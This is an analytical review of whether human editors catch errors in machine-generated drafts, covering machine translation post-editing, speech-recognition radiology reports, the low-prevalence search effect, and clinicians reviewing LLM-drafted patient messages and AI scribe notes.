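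Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment in which Japanese students corrected Google's translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. The passage was the same, but Google had since replaced its statistical system, which pieced translations together from phrases, with a neural network that wrote much more fluent Japanese. Forty-three students corrected the older translation, and 28 others with similar English ability corrected the newer one.

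| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Catch rate for major errors | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range across students | 41–93% | 40–90% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The residual-error formula gives 31 × (1 − 0.777) = 6.9 major errors left after editing the older draft and 10 × (1 − 0.68) = 3.2 after editing the newer one. The newer draft had 68% fewer major errors than the older one before editing and 54% fewer after. These figures leave out any errors the students introduced. The students changed less of the newer draft, so they probably introduced fewer errors into it.

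The catch rate may not have fallen. Yamada describes it as poorer in the abstract but reports in the conclusion that the difference was not significant. The newer draft had only ten major errors, so each one counts for ten percentage points, and one difficult sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students missed. The two groups could also have differed in ability, since they came from different years and partly from different universities. Both groups were students working on one text, so professionals might not show the same drop.

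### How far must draft errors fall?

Let *E* be the number of errors in the draft and *c* the catch rate. If editors introduce no errors of their own, the final text improves when:

**E(new) × (1 − c(new)) < E(old) × (1 − c(old))**

Dividing both sides by E(old) × (1 − c(new)) shows how small the new draft's share of the old errors must be. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the break-even condition. Draft errors must fall by more than:

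**(c(old) − c(new)) ÷ (1 − c(new))**

For Yamada's students this is 0.097 ÷ 0.32, or 30%. The newer draft had 10 major errors, and it would have led to a better final text than the earlier draft did with any number up to 21. With 10, the students would have left more errors than the earlier group only if their catch rate had fallen below 31%.

The same drop in percentage points matters more when the catch rate starts high:

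| Old catch rate | New catch rate | Draft errors must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 75% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% |

An editor who catches 80% of errors instead of 90% misses twice as many per hundred, so the draft must have half as many errors for the final text to have no more than before. Suppose the old draft had 100 errors and the editor missed 10. If the new draft has 60 errors and the editor catches 80% of them, 12 remain, which is 20% more than before even though the draft had 40% fewer errors.

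### Better systems leave harder errors

When the machine improves, the catch rate can fall even if the editor is just as good as before. Suppose an editor catches 90% of errors that make a sentence read badly and 55% of errors that leave it reading well, which is roughly what the translation studies suggest for professionals. If a draft has 80 errors of the first kind and 20 of the second, 17 remain after editing, a catch rate of 83%. If a better system makes only 20 errors of the first kind but still makes 20 of the second, 11 remain, and the catch rate is 72.5%.

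The final text is better only because it has fewer visible errors. The editor still leaves in nine errors that read well. A change like this can't make the final text worse unless the new system makes more errors of a kind that editors tend to miss.

The catch rate of Yamada's students may have fallen only because the newer draft lacked the easier errors. If ten of the 31 errors in the older draft were as hard as the ten in the newer one, students would have caught 6.8 of those ten and 17.3 (82%) of the other 21. Removing those 21 would by itself lower the catch rate from 77.7% to 68%.

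Yamada's analysis of the errors fits this explanation. The older draft had many untranslated words, overly literal phrases and grammatical mistakes, which are easy to spot. Most of these were gone from the newer draft. Its most common errors were mistranslations, as they were when the students translated from scratch. The same two sentences caused the most trouble in both experiments. One of these sentences said in English that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT, and the newer draft said that he had moved there. The Japanese read naturally, and most students left it unchanged.

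Yamada suspects that people are bad at catching the kinds of errors they would make themselves. That seems plausible for students who misunderstood the English, but a professional who knew the phrase would have had a better chance of catching the error.

A small study of professionals gives partial support to the idea that better systems leave less visible errors. Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia (2021), in *What Do Post-Editors Correct?*, trained a statistical and a neural system on the same medical texts. Four translators then corrected Spanish drafts of a 791-word extract from a cancer paper, two for each system. These are the average numbers of corrections they made:

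| Type of correction | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated words | 15 | 0 |
| Mistranslations | 29 | 18.5 |
| Omissions | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Medical terms | 15 | 30.5 |
| Fluency | 54 | 53.5 |
| Critical errors of any type | 12 | 5.5 |

Untranslated words, which any reader would notice, disappeared in the neural draft, while corrections of omissions and wrong terms increased. But corrections of fluency errors hardly changed and corrections of critical errors fell by half, which suggests that the neural system did not simply replace visible errors with dangerous ones. The study counted only what the translators changed, not what they missed. The two people who edited the statistical draft made 94 and 204 corrections, so a different pair might have produced quite different averages.

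A larger study found that better drafts don't reliably lead to better final translations. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues gave 15 professionals English texts with Czech drafts from 13 neural systems of varying quality. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the edited translations. The first editors changed less when the draft came from a better system, but the reviewers changed about the same amount either way. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the text before and after review was 0.94 for the lowest-scoring system and 0.93 for the highest.

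If the reviewers' changes are a fair measure of the errors the editors left, the better drafts saved the editors work but did not make the final text more accurate. That measure is rough because reviewers miss errors too. Most of the 13 systems were also close in quality, which makes any effect on the final text hard to see.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Editors might also become less likely to catch the same error once errors are rare. This is the prevalence effect, and most of the evidence for it comes from people searching images. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

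Professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the later session was an experiment, which may account for some of the difference, although one might expect them to take more care with real patients.

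Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognise one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. However, small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

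The effect was also stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Editors rarely find out what they have missed, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect for them. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite, counting more things as targets when real ones became rarer. An editor who reacted this way would make more needless changes to good text.

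Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. They had 20 young adults search pictures for tools, which were present in 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools, respectively. The others missed 10%, 19% and 31%. Many of the extra misses were apparently slips by people who had got used to answering "absent" in a second or two. Editors can also go back to a sentence, but they may not suddenly realise that they have passed over a plausible wrong word. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead, which a chance to go back would do less to correct.

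Some experiments with radiologists found that expecting more or fewer abnormalities had no significant effect on accuracy. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice after researchers told them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. But those numbers ranged from 9 to 22, so none of the radiologists had reason to think abnormalities were rare.

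Even where the effect is large, fewer targets usually get through in total. The last column here applies the miss rates to 1,000 images:

| Experiment | Targets per 1,000 images | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections allowed | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| | 20 | 31% | 6 |
| Evans and colleagues | 500 | 12% | 60 |
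| | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Targets became 25 to 50 times rarer, while the share missed rose at most about fourfold. Far fewer targets were therefore missed for the same number of items checked.

One result comes much closer to break-even. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items appeared in exactly 1% and 0.15% of bags, players would miss 0.8 of the more common items per 1,000 bags and 1.1 of the rarer ones. The rare items were different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to recognise anyway. Still, the result suggests that this drop in detection could matter most for drafts that are already very good.

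It probably explains little of the drop among Yamada's students, because major errors were not rare in their text. Even the newer draft had one in as many as 38% of its 26 segments.

Having more people check may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Pooling their answers did not reduce misses when 10% of the images were targets, and in one experiment larger groups missed more. If most people miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

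### Do people check less as drafts improve?

Recent work on this question is mostly theoretical. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who decides how long to check an AI draft that contains at most one important error. In his example, the error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but costs 600 minutes if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that the draft still has an undetected error is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Someone who knows the true error rate and follows this rule would get these results:

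| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, better software saves time but doesn't change the final error rate until drafts are good enough to use unchecked. That would fit what Zouhar and colleagues found, but the model ignores that editors seldom know the true error rate and that other people often bear the consequences of the errors they miss. It also assumes that enough checking will find any error, which is doubtful for errors that read well.

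In this model, the final text gets worse if people's trust grows faster than the software improves. Suppose the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 5%, but the editor believes only 0.5% have one and stops checking. The share of finished texts with an error then rises from 0.85% to 5%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability as central to whether a better AI improves the work they do together.

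Lijo tested the prediction about trust on an AI reviewer. When the reviewer's instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. People may respond differently to a stated error rate.

Employers may also find it harder to pay for careful checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping people attentive rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an editor who works harder and catches 90% of errors instead of 50% raises final accuracy from 95% to 99%. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same effort raises it from 99.5% to 99.9%. That gain is a tenth as large, so the editor would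 need ten times the bonus per percentage point to earn the same amount.

None of these papers measured whether human editors catch a smaller share of errors as AI drafts improve. To find out, researchers could seed the same errors in two versions of a draft, one with many other errors and one with almost none. If editors caught fewer of the seeded errors in the cleaner version, the difference could not be due to harder errors.

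## Is an edited draft more accurate than work done from scratch?

In radiology, an edited draft usually isn't more accurate. At three hospitals that used both methods, reports that radiologists dictated to software and corrected themselves were more than twice as likely to contain an error as reports that typists transcribed. Professional translators seem to make about as many errors correcting a machine translation as translating from scratch, or perhaps slightly fewer, though beginners may do worse.

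The number of errors left after editing can't alone show whether editing is more accurate, because the older methods leave errors too. In *Speech recognition in the radiology department*, Hammana, Lepanto and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies from 1992 to 2013 and found that 4.8% to 89% of speech-recognition reports contained an error, compared with 2.1% to 22% of transcribed ones. The lowest rate for speech recognition was far below the highest for transcription, but the studies covered different types of scan and measured different things. A fair comparison would test both methods in the same place and count errors the same way.

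Editing gives the more accurate text when it leaves fewer residual errors than *H*, the number left when people do the whole job the old way. With *E* errors in the draft, a catch rate of *c* and *I* errors introduced by the editor, that means:

**E × (1 − c) + I < H**

Suppose a draft has 20 errors, and the editor catches 80% of them and introduces one, leaving five. That is an improvement if work done from scratch would have had 11 errors, but not if it would have had two. To leave fewer than two, an editor who still introduced one error would have to catch more than 95% of those in the draft.

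### Three hospitals that used both methods

| Study | Any error, speech recognition | Any error, typist | Serious error, speech recognition | Serious error, typist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 2009–2010 | 52% | 22% | 23% | 4% |
| Tygerberg, 2010 | 26% | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| Aberdeen, 2002 | 4.8% | 2.1% | none | none |

The percentages are shares of reports, and each group of researchers defined serious errors in its own way.

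In Toronto, Sarah Basma and colleagues (2011) compared 308 breast imaging reports produced with speech recognition to 307 transcribed ones. They found major errors in 70 of the speech-recognition reports and 12 of the transcribed ones, which makes the speech-recognition reports about six times as likely to contain one. HealthExec's *AJR* describes them as eight times as likely, which is probably a ratio of odds, adjusted for other factors.

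Basma's reports came from meetings about cancer patients and mostly concerned complicated cases, which may have raised the error rates, but that should affect both methods. A bigger problem is that only 11 of the 33 people who dictated the reports used both methods, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, so some of the gap could reflect who preferred the software. Added words made up 18 of the 85 major errors in the speech-recognition reports but only one of the 14 in the transcribed reports, which suggests that the software mattered too. But typists also wrote wrong words, which made up half of their major errors.

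The Tygerberg comparison comes from a large public hospital in Cape Town. du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, took the first 300 reports of each kind from March 2010. One person searched them for errors, and three senior radiologists decided together which errors were clinically significant. The software had turned "no bony metastases" into "no boy metastases" and, in a description of a breathing tube, "appears low" into "appears no".

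Radiologists at Tygerberg had been using the software for only six weeks, so inexperience might explain their errors. Four years later, du Toit and colleagues examined another 300 speech-recognition reports and found that 24% still had an error. The share with a clinically significant error fell from 10% to 6%, which could be chance. The hospital had not updated the software between the two studies, so the follow-up tests the effect of practice but not of better software.

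Doctors at Aberdeen Royal Infirmary complained about errors in reports after the radiology department introduced speech recognition. A radiologist checked a week's reports from May 2002 and found errors in 56 of 1,160 speech-recognition reports and 15 of 727 transcribed ones. The error rate was 2.3 times as high with speech recognition, although AuntMinnie puts the increase at "more than 50%". None of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment, but 37 reports contained something unclear, such as a liver that was "empty-handed dense".

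None of these comparisons fully rules out the possibility that radiologists used speech recognition for harder scans. Rana, Hurst and colleagues (2005), in *Voice recognition for radiology reporting*, avoided this problem by entering reports on the same 220 examinations with both methods. Du Toit and colleagues cite that study as one that found more errors with speech recognition, so differences between the scans are unlikely to fully explain the extra errors.

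### How much of the gap comes from losing the typist?

When a hospital replaced typists with self-editing, software began producing the text and, at the same time, one fewer person read it. At Tygerberg, radiologists checked both transcribed and self-edited reports before signing, but a typist had already listened to every transcribed report and thought about what the words meant.

*The Role of Medical Transcriptionists in Producing High-Quality Documentation* (2015) found that transcriptionists corrected about one dictation in three. In another study, 79 experienced transcriptionists recorded the mistakes doctors made while dictating 2,391 files. The trade magazine For The Record reports 173 critical and 485 major errors in the inpatient records alone. It also splits these errors between speech recognition and ordinary transcription but doesn't give the number of files in each group, so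 the split doesn't show which method was more accurate. Software that recognised every word would still have reproduced all of the doctors' mistakes.

Typists may also cope better with accents. In Aberdeen, non-native English speakers had errors in 5.9% of their speech-recognition reports, compared with 4.2% for native speakers. With typists, the rates were 1.8% and 2.2%. Du Toit and colleagues found a similar gap with the software, 27.6% against 19.5%, at a hospital where neither typist had English as a first language. Basma's group found no such difference in Toronto, so the effect may depend on the software or on how strong the accents are.

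Speech recognition software works much better when hospitals keep a typist to correct its drafts. In *Introducing Speech Recognition Technology without Disrupting Radiologist Efficiency*, Crane, Branstetter and colleagues (2005) combined speech recognition with manual transcription and found that radiologists worked more efficiently because the proofread reports had fewer recognition errors. In the hospital notes Zhou and colleagues followed, typists and physicians together removed 96% of the software's errors.

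Probably few radiologists manage that. The ten Welsh radiologists whom Clark and colleagues filmed dictating and editing reports caught about nine errors in ten, even without phone calls to interrupt them. If physicians had caught 90% of the 8,161 errors in Zhou and colleagues' drafts on their own, about 816 would have remained instead of 328, or two and a half times as many. The gap in the three hospitals was about the same size. The match may be a coincidence, because the hospital studies counted reports with errors, not individual errors, but losing the typist could plausibly explain most of the gap.

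It would not explain why the gap was wider for serious errors, which were about four times as common with speech recognition at Tygerberg and six times as common in Toronto. Perhaps typists notice nonsense and contradictions more reliably than small slips. Software also makes errors that a person who understands the sentence would be unlikely to make.

Using typists took more of other people's time than speech recognition did. In *voice recognition versus transcriptionist error rates*, radiologists completed 13.3 MRI reports an hour with a typist and 8.6 with speech recognition, but these rates don't include the hours the typist worked. Typists' reports took one to four days to come back for approval, while those made with speech recognition were ready at once.

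### Speech recognition against a keyboard

To measure the effect of the software without the loss of a typist, researchers can have the same people do the same work with a microphone and with a keyboard. Hodgson and colleagues did this with 35 emergency doctors in Sydney, in an experiment published in 2017. The doctors made about four times as many errors with speech recognition and took 18% longer. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, then repeated the experiment after trying to fix the technical problems that had come up in the first one:

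| | Keyboard, first experiment | Speech recognition, first experiment | Keyboard, repeat | Speech recognition, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors other than typing mistakes | 32 | 138 | 26 | 137 |
| – attributed to the technology | 2 | 92 | 1 | 98 |
| – all others | 30 | 46 | 25 | 39 |
| Typing mistakes | 213 | 252 | 86 | 64 |
| Average time per task | 140 s | 165 s | 160 s | 176 s |

The fourfold difference comes mostly from errors that the researchers attributed to the software, the hardware or the connection between the dictation program and the patient record. Without those errors, speech recognition led to about one and a half times as many errors as the keyboard in both experiments. Typing mistakes were more common with speech recognition in the first experiment but less common in the repeat, after the researchers turned on a spell-checker.

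Hodgson and colleagues counted some errors that the doctors had already corrected, such as opening the wrong patient's record and then switching to the right one, so these figures don't measure how many errors remained. Besides dictating text, the doctors had to assign themselves to patients, look up test results and place orders, often with spoken commands. Some commands failed or took the doctor to the wrong part of the record. Hodgson and colleagues suggest that speech recognition may suit long passages of text better than menus.

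The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding speech recognition to a complicated record system causes errors, but weak evidence that a doctor's edited dictation is less accurate than the same doctor's typing. Doctors also make mistakes when they type, and no typist checks those either. Some studies have found fewer errors with speech recognition. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* describes one in an emergency department in which typed reports had spelling and punctuation mistakes while speech-recognition reports had no grammatical errors. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a German study of nursing homes, cites two others in which speech recognition led to fewer errors than typing or paper records.

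### Post-editing against translation from scratch

Translators who switch to post-editing don't necessarily lose a second reader. They already checked their own work, and an agency can have a colleague revise the translation whether or not a machine drafted it. Translators also make errors when they work from scratch, so a post-editor has a lower standard to beat than a radiologist who used to have a typist.

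Elaine O'Curran of Welocalize, a translation company, looked for a difference in a 2014 case study. Six professionals worked on help texts for antivirus software, two for each language. About three quarters of the words that reviewers checked came with a machine translation to correct, and the translators translated the rest from scratch. The reviewers did not know which was which. O'Curran, in *Translation Quality in Post-Edited versus Human-Translated Segments*, reports these errors per 1,000 words:

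| | Post-edited | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| French | 3.98 | 5.83 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 8.49 | 9.03 |

Post-editing had a lower error rate than translation from scratch in all three languages, but the comparison is based on very few errors. The rates and word counts imply 25 errors in the post-edited text and only ten in the text translated from scratch, only one of them in Spanish. The paper lists 30 errors for translation from scratch because it multiplied the actual number by three to allow for the shorter text. With three fewer errors, translation from scratch would have had the lower overall rate. The finding that translation from scratch produced three times as many stylistic errors is based on two actual errors under each method.

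Error rates differed far more between languages than between methods. The Portuguese translations had five to six times as many errors per word as the Spanish ones, whether the translators post-edited machine output or worked from scratch. Three of the six translators failed the company's quality standard, which suggests that choosing a good translator matters more than choosing the method.

Earlier studies mostly found the same thing. O'Curran cites a 2010 study at the software company Autodesk, in which 12 professionals made fewer errors when post-editing, and a 2009 study in which raters found post-edited text clearer and more accurate but worse in style. But according to O'Curran, an experiment by Guerberof found 26% more errors in post-edited segments than in those translated from scratch. Jia, Carl and Wang (2019), in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare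 with from-scratch translation?*, cite what appears to be the same work as finding fewer errors after post-editing.

Jia and colleagues ran their own experiment with 30 postgraduate students in China, who worked on four short English texts. For each text, half the students corrected Google's Chinese translation and the other half translated from scratch. Four raters then scored some of the results from 1 to 4:

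| | Google's draft | Post-edited | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher manual, accuracy | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| Dishwasher manual, fluency | 2.88 | 3.25 | 3.31 |
| Coca-Cola brochure, accuracy | 3.03 | 3.19 | 3.16 |
| Coca-Cola brochure, fluency | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.19 |

Jia and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between post-editing and translation from scratch, and conclude that the two gave equivalent results. Their data are too weak to support that conclusion, because the raters scored the work of only six students and agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A real difference could easily have gone undetected.

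When the raters had to pick the best version of each sentence, they chose a translation from scratch 60% of the time and a post-edited one 34%. Even when several versions had identical scores for accuracy and fluency, they usually chose one translated from scratch. Jia and colleagues think style may be the reason, which would fit the 2009 study.

### Beginners with a draft they can't judge

Less experienced students did worse when they edited a machine draft. Zhang and Qian (2023), in *The impact of machine translation on the translation quality*, had ten second-year undergraduates translate one English news text of about 300 words into Chinese and post-edit a machine translation of another. Three teachers gave them an average of 76.7 points for translating from scratch and 70.8 for post-editing. Accuracy and fluency scores fell by about the same amount.

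Zhang and Qian also found more accuracy errors with post-editing, an average of 17.9 per text compared with 14.4 from scratch. Total errors were higher too, at 24.8 compared with 22.3, but that difference was not statistically significant. The students took about an hour either way.

It seems that all ten students translated the same text from scratch and post-edited the same second text, so part of the difference could come from the texts. Zhang and Qian rewrote both until they had similar vocabulary, sentence lengths and numbers of difficult passages, but students could still make a few more errors on one than on the other. The students also had only a printed dictionary and no internet. That may have hurt them more when they post-edited, because a doubtful phrase in a draft is hard to check without searching online.

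The students' own translations had more than 14 accuracy errors per text, so they should have been easy to improve on. The students apparently did worse when they edited a draft, which suggests that they couldn't recognise many of its errors. Zhang and Qian don't report how many errors the draft contained, so nobody can calculate the students' catch rate. But the result would fit Yamada's suspicion that people are bad at catching the kinds of errors they would make themselves.

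When the students post-edited, they also tended to make the same mistake in the same words, whereas when they translated from scratch they got the same phrase wrong in different ways. Comparing several translations to find doubtful passages would therefore help a teacher or reviser less, because the students would share the machine's mistakes.

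## Do people catch errors in drafts written by language models?

In a 2025 experiment, doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients caught only about a third of the serious errors. Radiologists in a small pilot study seem to have caught most of the errors in simulated AI reports, perhaps because they had to look at the scan anyway. Researchers have found many errors in AI drafts of visit notes, but they know much less about how many remain after a clinician edits the note.

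### What the editor has to check

Speech recognition and machine translation are meant to reproduce a source, so an editor can compare the draft with the recording or the original text. A language model that drafts a visit note or a reply to a patient also selects what to include, and it may add claims that are not in any source.

AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations in two steps. O'Kane and colleagues explain that speech recognition first produces a transcript, which a language model then turns into a note. The transcript only has to match what people said, but writing the note takes judgement about what matters and what can safely be left out.

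SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an error from a test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. A clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. An editor who searched the transcript for "thumb splint" would find the suggestion, but would have to read on to the change of mind to catch the error.

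Sometimes an editor can't correct a note even with the full recording of the visit. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists tried two AI scribes with actors as patients. One specialist complained that a note listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about allergies. An editor could confirm from the recording that the question never came up, but would need the patient or the medical record to find out whether the patient had any. Cardiologists in the study doubted that notes based on the conversation alone could ever be sufficient, because cardiologists rely so heavily on earlier scans and blood tests.

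A scribe also can't record what a clinician sees but doesn't say aloud. An expert quoted by The Hospitalist says that notes often lack physical examination findings for this reason. A note can therefore summarize the recording accurately and still omit part of what happened in the visit.

### Replies to patients' messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts had significant errors:

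- a typing mistake in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, so they caught about a third. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only one corrected all four. Translators did better with a language model's drafts in van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, fixing 62.5% of the planted errors without help. However, they had the source text beside them and were looking for different kinds of errors.

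The physicians must have missed all four errors at nearly the same rate, because the average is so close to the minimum of 65%. This is surprising, since the misspelled drug name was visible on the page, while recognising the child's diabetes took medical reasoning. Perhaps some physicians noticed the misspelling and thought it harmless.

For each faulty draft, at least four physicians made edits but left the error in (13 missed it, and at most nine of those made no edits). Editing a draft therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a physician has checked it, and a hospital that monitored only how often doctors changed the drafts would count these physicians as careful reviewers.

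The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, a far higher share than in the experiments that found a strong prevalence effect, so rarity probably explains little. Lack of knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation for missing the vaccination error, because a physician who didn't know that the guidance had changed could read the draft closely and still approve it.

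Automation bias may also have contributed, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. But all of them worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have recognised the child's condition if the draft hadn't suggested a stomach bug.

Clinicians may be more selective in real practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 study of 75 health professionals in New York, found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in pilot projects and that clinicians almost always needed to edit the drafts they used. Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians reject the right drafts. They presumably use the ones that look correct, which can include a reply that mistakes a dangerous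 illness for a stomach bug.

Some faulty drafts contain no false statement. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. In one, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the drug might call for some changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Fact-checking the draft would not have led to that question. The physician had to think through the patient's problem as if writing the reply from scratch.

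### Draft reports on chest scans

The most encouraging result comes from a much smaller study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). One qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from an AI draft for half the scans and from a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, without seeing the scans. The researchers then had it add one to three errors to half of the drafts, such as reporting an abnormality that wasn't there or leaving out one that was. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct.

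With the drafts, the median time per report fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. That difference was not statistically significant, and Acosta and colleagues concluded that the drafts sped up reporting while maintaining accuracy.

The study is too small to support the second half of that conclusion. The averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 errors in 29 reports without. If errors occurred independently, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more. Drafts could therefore have greatly improved accuracy or seriously reduced it.

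Researchers would need about 230 errors in each group to rule out a 20% increase in errors, if the two methods were equally accurate. At this study's error rates, that means at least 700 reports with each method. The finding on speed is statistically stronger, but it also comes from three readers. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the seeded errors the readers corrected, but a rough estimate is possible. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have had seeded errors, with an average of two each, or about 30 errors in total. Even if all eight errors in the signed reports had come from the drafts, the readers would have removed 22 of the 30, or 73%. The true figure could be lower if the independent radiologist missed some errors or didn't consider them clinically significant.

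A catch rate that high would be about twice that of the physicians who answered messages. One likely reason is that a radiologist has to study the images to report on a scan, and can check a claim about fluid around the lungs directly against them. The primary care physicians could read the patient's message and the draft and agree with both without first working out their own answer. But the readers in the pilot also had their attention drawn to every abnormal finding, and three people are too few to show how radiologists in general would perform.

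Four of the paper's seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them had co-founded the company. They disclosed this. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to want an independent repeat, especially since the paper presents finding no significant difference as evidence that accuracy didn't drop.

Larger studies haven't settled whether people catch these errors. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-drafted imaging reports in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* and judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results for any outcome. Time savings were also inconsistent. In one study of brain MRI scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but using AI to draft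 the radiologist's conclusions increased editing time.

### Errors in AI-written visit notes

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to rate some of the drafts for errors, and the physicians rated 356:

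| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something that was said | 9.3% |
| Could have led to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 1.1% |
| **Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected** | **5.3%** |

In one draft, the scribe listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, and in another it wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The physicians found no problems in 68% of the drafts.

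These figures come from physicians who judged notes on their own visits, usually the same day and without a transcript to check them against. If they forgot a symptom that the scribe had also left out, they would have rated the draft complete. The true error rates are therefore probably higher, though the physicians were volunteers and may have differed from their colleagues.

A test with known scripts found many more faulty drafts. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a separate study from the one on patient messages, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents and researchers act out 11 consultations in front of two commercial scribes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%), and 88 of the errors (69%) were omissions. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites another simulation, in which scribes omitted or got wrong an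 average of 26.3% of the key clinical details.

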